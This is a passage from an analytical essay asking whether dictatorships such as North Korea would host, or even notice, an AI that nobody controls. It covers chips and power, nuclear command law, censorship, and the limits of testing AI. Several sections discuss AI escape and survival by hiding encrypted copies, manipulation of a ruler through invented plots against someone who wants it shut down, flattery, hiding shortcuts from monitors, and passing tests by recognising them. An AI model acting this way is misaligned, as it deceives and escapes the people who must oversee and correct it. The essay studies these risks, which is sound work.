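Other groups have moved faster. In March 2026, Microsoft (2026) described hackers' use of AI agents in general as early experiments, limited by unreliability and the risk to their operations. In September, after examining 13 malicious files, Genians reported its first signs of Kimsuky using AI coding agents in attacks (The Korea Times, 2026). By late October, Microsoft had placed three North Korean groups at the highest of its four stages of AI adoption, and two others had begun using an AI hacking agent called ARTEX, according to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into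 daily operations* (2026). Microsoft still judged that people were directing the operations.

The hackers' early caution is some evidence that North Korea would refuse to host an AI it couldn't control. If they hesitated to use agents because the agents might fail or expose them, an agent nobody could direct would be worse on both counts. But they seem to have lost much of that caution within seven months, once the agents became more useful.

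38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* describes a wider programme that began with industrial automation, to make up for shortages of labour and materials in farming, manufacturing and logistics. The country's IT workers now use AI to write résumés, disguise their voices and answer questions during job interviews. The armed forces are experimenting with autonomous systems and attack drones. The intelligence agency that runs Kimsuky also has a newer unit, Research Center 227, and is reportedly setting up such units near the universities that train the country's programmers.

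Some North Korean IT workers have permission to steal their employers' designs, and some seek jobs at AI companies. One interviewed with such a company while feeding subtitles of the conversation into a language model, and on the same day drew interest from about 20 other companies, all for work on AI. North Korea might therefore steal a frontier model long before an escaped one contacted it for help. According to 38 North, the country generally prefers to adapt what others have made, often with few changes. That preference would make it more likely to take in a ready-made AI, but even more likely to download an open-weight model, since the hacking group Kimsuky can delete its copy whenever it likes.

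### Chips, electricity and bandwidth

Lack of hardware is the best argument against North Korea hosting a large AI. Khang Vu, a political scientist at Boston College, argues in *North Korea's Risky Bet on Military AI* (2026) that export controls keep the country from getting enough advanced chips for large-scale training, despite some smuggling. North Korea generated only 4.2 per cent as much electricity as South Korea in 2024, which Vu considers too little to power the data centres such training needs. A North Korean programmer who had defected also named hardware as an obstacle, along with limited internet access and limited contact with foreign researchers, in NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* (2024).

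These limits matter much more for training an AI than for running one that already exists. North Korea's electricity generation works out at about 25 terawatt-hours a year, roughly 4 per cent of South Korea's 600. That averages just under 3 gigawatts, and a one-gigawatt data centre of the kind American companies build for training would use about a third of it. But 10,000 modern chips and their cooling need perhaps 15 megawatts, or about 0.5 per cent. The government builds missiles while provincial towns go without electricity, so it could find that much power if it wanted to.

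North Korea could probably also afford the chips. At a hypothetical black-market price of $50,000 each, 10,000 chips would cost $500 million, a quarter of what the country's hackers stole in 2025. It would be harder to smuggle in the roughly 1,250 eight-chip servers, install them and keep them working without the manufacturer's help. Russia promised cooperation on AI in its 2024 agreement with North Korea, but it is short of advanced chips itself.

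Limited bandwidth would hardly keep an AI out of North Korea. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. A link with 100 megabits per second of spare capacity could transfer it in about 22 hours, or a courier could bring it in on a pocket-sized disk. Thousands of agents working on foreign networks at once would need far more capacity, and all their traffic would leave the country on a Chinese or Russian company's cable.

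North Korea is therefore a poor place for an AI that wants to grow quickly, though it could support a modest number of copies. An AI with a choice of hosts would have little reason to put its main operation there. An AI that other governments were hunting might accept North Korea anyway.

### What isolation would hide

North Korea has already hidden a large technical project at a site that foreign satellites watched constantly. In November 2010, its officials showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory in the United States, what they said were 2,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. International inspectors had left the year before, and the plant surprised Hecker. A 15-megawatt data centre would be easier to hide because it needs no uranium and might pass for a factory from above.

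Outsiders would learn little about an AI in North Korea from the country's telephones or press. Local employees could not safely post photographs of the building that housed it, and no independent auditor could ask what was inside. The officials who supervise hackers would already know how to keep a valuable online operation secret from other North Koreans.

China would have a better chance than the United States of noticing an AI hosted in North Korea. Chinese and Russian carriers can see how much traffic leaves the country and where it goes, even if encryption hides the contents, and a new data centre would stand out more in a country with so few connections. The carriers could also cut off the traffic. An AI in Pyongyang would then depend on the tolerance of China, whose leader has publicly committed to keeping AI under human control. An AI that mostly designed weapons and rarely used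 the network would avoid this problem.

Others have also tried to cut the country off. Fortune cites a report that the first Trump administration carried out cyberattacks to reduce North Korea's internet access, and in 2022 an American hacker working alone repeatedly knocked much of the country offline. A second link makes the country harder to cut off, but North Korea still can't guarantee a dependable connection.

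North Korea can also offer an AI the protection of its nuclear weapons. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, gives an estimate of 60 to 100 weapons as of July 2026. Rivals who might bomb a data centre in another poor country would have to consider that bombing one in North Korea could start a nuclear war. Shulman included North Korea among the governments that escaped AIs might approach, and its arsenal may be a better reason to approach it than its computing resources.

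### Running the AI on computers elsewhere

The AI could get better computers by running in other countries while North Koreans helped it remotely. Some North Koreans already work remotely through computers abroad. Mascellino (2026) reports in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* that the security company Nisos infiltrated a group of North Korean IT workers who used AI in job interviews and a "laptop farm" in the United States. In a laptop farm, an accomplice keeps the computers that employers have sent to their supposed American staff, and the real workers log in from abroad.

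To rent chips from a cloud company, an AI might need identity documents, a bank account and sometimes a face on a video call. North Korean teams have years of practice in supplying all three. A state that knowingly helped an AI stay online in this way would be a host, even if none of the chips were on its territory. Foreign investigators would find it hard to tell such an operation from ordinary North Korean fraud.

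But North Korea could do little to protect an AI running on servers abroad. In October 2026 the US Justice Department charged 14 people with helping North Korean IT workers, announced two arrests and seized 187 devices (Reddy, 2026, *US announces sweeping crackdown on North Koreans working for American IT firms*). Police who found an AI on rented servers in Ohio could seize those too, and North Korea's missiles would not deter them.

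A more practical arrangement would be for the AI to work abroad and leave a spare copy on a disk in North Korea. If foreign governments shut down every running copy, officials in Pyongyang could start it again. Storing the disk would require almost no chips, electricity or bandwidth, and few other states could keep it as safe from foreign courts and police. But the AI would have to trust those officials to restart it and connect it to the internet. It might do better to hide encrypted copies on servers around the world and tell no government.

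### The 2022 law on automatic nuclear strikes

Kim has already planned for a moment when he can no longer give orders. Under a law of September 2022, if an attack puts the command of the nuclear forces in danger, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". South Korea and the United States have rehearsed strikes on the North Korean leadership, and the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* describes the law as a warning to them that killing Kim would not save them from retaliation.

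The word "automatically" could refer to a machine like the Soviet Perimeter system, but it doesn't have to. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) describes five ways Kim could plan for his own absence, each with a drawback.

| Model | What happens if Kim can't give orders | Main drawback for Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Commanders carry out an order he prepared in advance | Enemies have a strong reason to strike him first |
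| Devolution | A successor he has named takes over | The successor may become a rival |
| Delegation | Officers carry out a launch he has already ordered, with some discretion | He may die before he gives the order |
| Pre-delegation | Officers may launch on conditions he has set | They may launch by mistake, and he admits that others are fit to decide |
| Hybrid | A few elite units have some authority over short-range weapons | The same risks of delegation, in fewer units |

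38 North considers the law closest to the automatic model, probably with an order that Kim writes or records beforehand. The law also sets up a command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, to assist him from the decision to the launch, which suggests that people remain involved. The law gives no successor the authority to launch. Kim has replaced his senior commanders far more often than his father and grandfather did, so he is unlikely to have let them decide whether to launch.

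Sources disagree somewhat about what has happened since. Vu writes that North Korea's strategy now includes giving field commanders advance authority to launch. Cole (2026) writes in *North Korea drops new constitution* that a revised constitution, which the regime published online in November 2026, strengthens Kim's own authority over the nuclear forces. These could both be true if Kim has delegated an authority that he still holds by law.

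AI may get a larger role in the system. In early 2026 the ruling party's congress called for AI in every branch of the armed forces, including the one that operates the nuclear missiles, and 38 North expects experiments with AI in the command of strategic forces. Vu warns that such an AI might mistake a broken connection for an attack on the leadership, particularly since North Korea has so little realistic data to train it on. Even an AI that made this mistake would be trying to carry out Kim's plan, whereas an uncontrolled AI would have its own plans, which Kim would have to deal with while he was still alive and in charge.

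The law is therefore better evidence of how far Kim will go to keep final authority than of any willingness to share power with a machine. His distrust of his generals could still push him towards using a machine. A successor might choose not to retaliate in order to save himself, while a simple program would retaliate as programmed. But an uncontrolled AI might also choose not to retaliate if an attacker offered to spare its data centre.

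Kim could also try to use an AI as a deterrent by threatening that it would get loose on the world's networks if anyone killed him. The threat might even be stronger if nobody could call the AI back. No source suggests that North Korea has considered this, and the obvious flaw is that the AI would have a good reason to bring about Kim's death if that would free it.

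## Whether a ruler would recognise an AI that cannot be commanded

Fear of an uncontrolled AI protects a regime only if someone in it can tell that the AI is uncontrolled. In the bargain Shulman imagines, the ruler would know because the AI would tell him that it had escaped and wanted shelter. He might well not know if his own AI had gradually stopped obeying, or if an escaped AI posed as an ordinary product. If the government never found out, the AI could use its chips and electricity without the government having agreed to host it.

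### Why rulers hear too little bad news

People who live under a repressive government learn to keep their complaints to themselves, so repression can leave a ruler less secure by hiding discontent from him. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the "dictator's dilemma". *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a formal model. If the regime is repressive enough, neither the ruler nor his opponents can tell how popular he is. He may then send out his security forces when there is no threat, or hold them back when there is one.

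Rulers have found partial remedies. The political scientist Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, mentions petition systems and opinion polls whose results only officials may read, which let a ruler learn what the public thinks without the public learning it too. Gehlbach and colleagues find that partly competitive elections can also help, because they reveal some discontent in a controlled way.

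Officials further distort the information that reaches a ruler. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that local authorities tend to play down incidents when their leaders demand stability and exaggerate threats when their leaders demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems to the state also have reasons to overstate how well the systems work.

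News of a disobedient AI would have to pass through the same offices. An engineer who noticed that a ministry's agent was ignoring corrections would have to report a failure, perhaps his own, to a superior who had promised the minister that the agent would save money. If a warning had to pass through five officials, and each independently passed it on intact 70 per cent of the time, it would reach the ruler intact about 17 per cent of the time.

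Warnings get lost in free countries too, as happened at OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face, though nobody there risked prison for speaking up. Fear would make such failures more likely in a dictatorship, which would also have no free press to report the news instead.

### What censorship does to an AI's training data

In a study of what he called the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", the political scientist Eddie Yang tested whether AI could solve this problem by reading everything a ruler's subjects write. An AI that learns from public posts learns only what people dare to post. Yang argues that the more a regime represses its people, the less useful information their posts contain and the worse the AI performs.

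According to Farrell, Yang started with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. He scored how politically sensitive each post was using a real model from an unnamed Chinese social media company. This let him approximate the methods Chinese censors use. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, the AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression beforehand. Its accuracy fell furthest in crises, when people stop hiding their views and a censor most needs to understand them.

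Giving the AI more of the same data barely helped. But its accuracy improved significantly when Yang added Twitter posts on similar subjects by Chinese-language users, who used language that people in China avoid. Farrell cautions that these users are an imperfect guide to what people in China would say if they were free to.

Yang's results are good evidence that censorship can leave a censor's own software unable to recognise dangerous phrases, because it has never encountered them. They are less informative about whether a regime would host an AI it cannot control. The software failed because it lacked information, but an uncontrolled AI might know much more than the ruler and choose what to tell him.

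The experiment even suggests a reason to host such an AI. An escaped American model would probably have learned from a largely uncensored internet, so it might understand a dictator's subjects better than an AI trained on their public posts. But the regime could get much of this benefit by collecting foreign data or downloading a foreign open-weight model. Yang argued in a 2023 article that autocracies gain by taking valuable data from democracies, according to *Eddie Yang*, his author page at the Journal of Democracy.

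One reader of Farrell's article objected that the Chinese Communist Party has held power since 1949 without especially good data on public opinion. Reports from local officials and informants had been enough, the reader argued, and might continue to be. This is a fair objection to any claim that poor information soon brings down a regime. But the Party's informants have been watching people, who meet, talk and make mistakes that a neighbour can notice, and a neighbour would not see an AI copy itself to another server.

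### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a broader problem with AI that predicts who will cause trouble, which they call the "autocrat's calibration dilemma". Such a system gives each person a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as dangerous. With a lower threshold, the police catch more real opponents but also harass more innocent people, who may then turn against the regime.

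False alarms far outnumber real threats because real opponents are rare. In one of their examples, a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It will probably catch all or nearly all of the ten. It will also flag 1 per cent of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat.

They conclude that no amount of computing power can remove the problem, which is too strong if more computing power improves accuracy. At 99.999 per cent accuracy, the same system would flag only about ten innocent people. Their better argument is that accuracy won't stay that high, because people learn which words and journeys attract attention and avoid them. They also accept that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect. That fits Beraja and colleagues' finding that facial recognition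 helped Chinese authorities suppress unrest.

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect regimes to swing between the two errors, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is China's pandemic health code, which gave each person a colour that determined whether they could travel. In 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to keep them from a protest. After demonstrations in several cities that November, the government abruptly dropped most of its restrictions. But the economy was also under strain and the virus had changed, so the reversal is weak evidence about errors in an AI system.

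All of this concerns people, but the same arithmetic applies to a security service looking for uncontrolled AI agents among ordinary ones. If ministries ran 100,000 agents and ten were uncontrolled, a test that was 99 per cent accurate would find about ten of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Each alarm might mean shutting down a port or a payroll system while engineers investigated. Officials would soon be under pressure to raise the threshold for an alarm.

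The service would have some advantages over police who watch citizens. Engineers can run the same agent through a test a thousand times, which police can't do with a person. Copies of one model probably share their faults, so engineers who found one bad agent would know where to look for others. And a single AI that arrived offering help would get far more scrutiny than one agent among 100,000.

### Sejanus and the emperor on Capri

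In a 2018 article, Harari argued that AI could turn dictators' habit of gathering all information in one place from a handicap into an advantage. Farrell and two colleagues replied in *Foreign Affairs* that officials would keep sending the centre bad data. In *Nexus*, Harari still thinks AI could favour centralised rule. But a ruler who receives all his information through one channel depends on whoever controls it, and Harari adds that the AI might end up in charge of the dictator.

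Harari's example is the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to the island of Capri and left much of the government to Sejanus, the commander of his bodyguard. In Harari's account, Sejanus controlled both the emperor's guards and his communications with the outside world, which reduced Tiberius to a puppet. If Tiberius had tried to resist, Sejanus could have kept him on the island and told the Senate he was too ill to travel.

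An AI seeking power in a dictatorship might need to win over only one person, whereas in a democracy it would have to get past legislators, judges, officials and voters. Harari therefore thinks that dictators are probably the weakest point in humanity's defences, and that an AI's easiest route to power is "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius".

An AI could control a ruler without giving him orders. *The Rise of AI Agents*, a summary of the book, describes a dictator who hands control to an algorithm by only ever choosing from the options it offers him. He would probably not notice, because he would likely judge his control by whether the AI did as he told it, and it would carry out every decision he made.

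The main dispute is whether paranoia makes a ruler easier or harder to capture. Harari thinks it makes him easier to capture, and cites the concubines, eunuchs and counsellors who knew how to manipulate frightened sultans and Chinese emperors. An AI could begin by exposing a few real plots. Once the ruler had confirmed these, it could invent a plot and blame it on the general who wanted to switch it off.

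One reply is that a suspicious ruler trusts no adviser, human or otherwise, and Sejanus's story partly supports this. According to the ancient historian Josephus, Tiberius's sister-in-law Antonia warned him of a conspiracy, so Sejanus did not control all the information that reached the emperor on Capri. Tiberius secretly won over Macro, who commanded Rome's night watch. Sejanus was arrested and put to death in AD 31, and Tiberius ruled for another six years. Harari adds that Macro later had Tiberius killed, but ancient writers disagree about how he died. Reason's review, *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, criticises Harari for passing over inconvenient details in his haste to tell a crisp story.

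According to Harari, Sejanus fell because he became absorbed in running the empire and lost touch with the daily business of Rome's security forces, which gave Tiberius a chance to remove him. The comparison is more worrying for an AI, which could handle both jobs by running thousands of copies. But it would still have trouble intercepting a note that a relative carried by hand, so a ruler who kept a few channels off the network would be better protected than one who did everything online.

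### Whether parties and rival services would notice

In a party-led regime, an AI that had gained control over the leader would still have to deal with the people around him. China's leaders receive reports from ministries, party bodies and several security agencies, and an agency that disliked a rival's favourite AI would have a strong reason to expose it. A personalist ruler such as Putin or Kim has fewer people near him who could safely tell him that his most useful adviser was deceiving him. Harari's argument therefore fits Russia and North Korea better than it fits China.

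Having many watchers helps only if they form their views separately. If three agencies used copies of the same model to draft their reports, the leader would learn little from their agreement. Rivals also accuse one another whether or not there is any wrongdoing to find. After hearing many false charges against an AI, a ruler might dismiss a true one.

Distrusting a messenger can be as dangerous as trusting one. In 1941 Joseph Stalin, a suspicious man, received repeated warnings that Germany was about to invade, and dismissed many of them as attempts to draw him into a war. A similarly suspicious ruler might dismiss a genuine American warning about an AI on his servers.

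A dictator could set up an independent body to supervise the AI, but Harari points out that such a body might also limit the dictator's own power. It would need engineers who could refuse an order and inspectors whom the AI's backers could not fire. Creating it would be hardest for the rulers who have done the most to abolish such institutions.

Harari's argument also suggests how a regime that had unknowingly lost control of its own AI could later become a host. If the ruler eventually learned that nobody could direct the AI, he would already be relying on it for advice, including advice on how to respond to that discovery.

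### What the makers themselves can miss

The companies that build AI models know far more about them than any dictator's security service would, but they still cannot always tell what a model is doing. One difficulty is that chatbots can flatter their users, because developers train them partly on what people like to hear, which includes being told they are right. In 2025 a leading company withdrew an update to its chatbot because the new version was too flattering.

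An AI that flattered a ruler, even without a hidden plan, would make it harder for him to judge whether he was in control. It would look loyal because it praised his strategy and agreed with his orders. Another AI might tell him that his war was going badly, and he could easily mistake its honesty for disobedience, even if engineers could correct it and shut it down at any time. Rulers who prefer agreeable subordinates have made this mistake with people for centuries.

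Inspectors can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act, which sometimes includes an explicit plan to cheat. But research in 2025 and 2026 found that models may leave out things that influenced their answers, or take a shortcut without mentioning it. Punishing a model for what it writes there can make the problem worse, because the model may learn to stop mentioning the shortcut while still taking it.

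That resembles what happens to citizens under censorship, and it could be a particular problem for authoritarian regimes. A state used to punishing forbidden statements might well train its AI never to write anything disloyal. Its inspectors would then read loyal reasoning and learn very little about what the AI was going to do.

By late 2026 leading laboratories were also reporting trouble containing their strongest models in internal tests. They had the models' training records, earlier versions for comparison, and staff who had spent years on the problem. A security service that received an escaped model would have none of the records. If the AI stayed on servers abroad and dealt with the regime through messages, the service could not inspect the model at all.

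Spies have some relevant skills. They are used to handling sources who may be working for somebody else, and they routinely check one source's story against another's. They can also keep a machine in a locked room without a network connection, and they have no customers pressing them to release a product quickly. These habits would be more useful for checking what an AI said about the outside world than for discovering what it would do once it had more power, because an AI could report truthfully until then and still behave differently afterwards.

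### What a passed test would tell a ruler

The most direct test is to give the AI a chance to misbehave and see whether it does. Engineers might order a shutdown, or leave open a network connection that appeared unwatched. Gehlbach and colleagues think partly competitive elections bring out a population's hidden opposition under controlled conditions, and these tests would do roughly the same for an AI. But an AI may behave well because it recognises the test, and the Chinese safety framework already lists models that adjusted their performance when they recognised they were being tested.

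Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that an AI is uncontrolled, and tests it. The test catches 80 per cent of uncontrolled AIs that don't realise they are being tested, and wrongly fails 10 per cent of controllable ones. Uncontrolled AIs that realise they are being tested always pass.

| How often an uncontrolled AI recognises the test | Uncontrolled AIs that pass | Chance that an AI which passes is uncontrolled |
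|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | about 9% |
| Half the time | 60% | about 22% |
| Always | 100% | about 32% |

In the last row, a pass gives the ruler slightly more reason to suspect the AI, because an honest system sometimes fails the test and a dishonest one never does. A ruler who did not know how often the AI recognised tests could not tell which row applied.

### Refusing an AI that would have obeyed

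A regime that worried about all this could make the opposite mistake and reject an AI that it could control. How often it did so would depend on how much it needed the help. Take the ruler from the earlier example, who has a 5 per cent chance of losing power in a quiet year and a 40 per cent chance in a year when he is losing a war. An AI's help would cut these risks to 2 and 20 per cent. Suppose that a controllable AI adds no risk, while an uncontrolled one has a 50 per cent chance of removing him within the year.

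If he cares only about keeping power for that year, he should accept the AI in peacetime only if the chance that it is uncontrolled is below about 6 per cent, but in the war he should accept it at anything below 50 per cent. The results in the table range from 9 to 32 per cent, so he would accept the AI in the war whatever its result, and reject it in peacetime even if it was more than 90 per cent likely to obey him. Better tests would therefore change his decision more easily in peacetime than in a crisis.

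The wartime ruler would be a borderline case of a host, since he would know only that there was about a one-in-three chance the AI was uncontrolled. Some of the governments most likely to shelter an uncontrolled AI may likewise have grounds for suspicion and a strong reason not to investigate.

A ruler who accepts a dangerous AI may discover his mistake, perhaps too late, but one who refuses a safe AI will probably never learn that it would have obeyed. He has no reason to drop his suspicion until a rival gains an advantage from a similar system. He might then swing from a ban to hurried adoption, much as Anastasopoulos and Lian describe regimes swinging between harsh and lax surveillance.

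A ban could also leave him knowing less about the AI already in his government. Officials who depended on an agent might keep a copy running after the order to delete it, and they could not report strange behaviour without admitting they had disobeyed.
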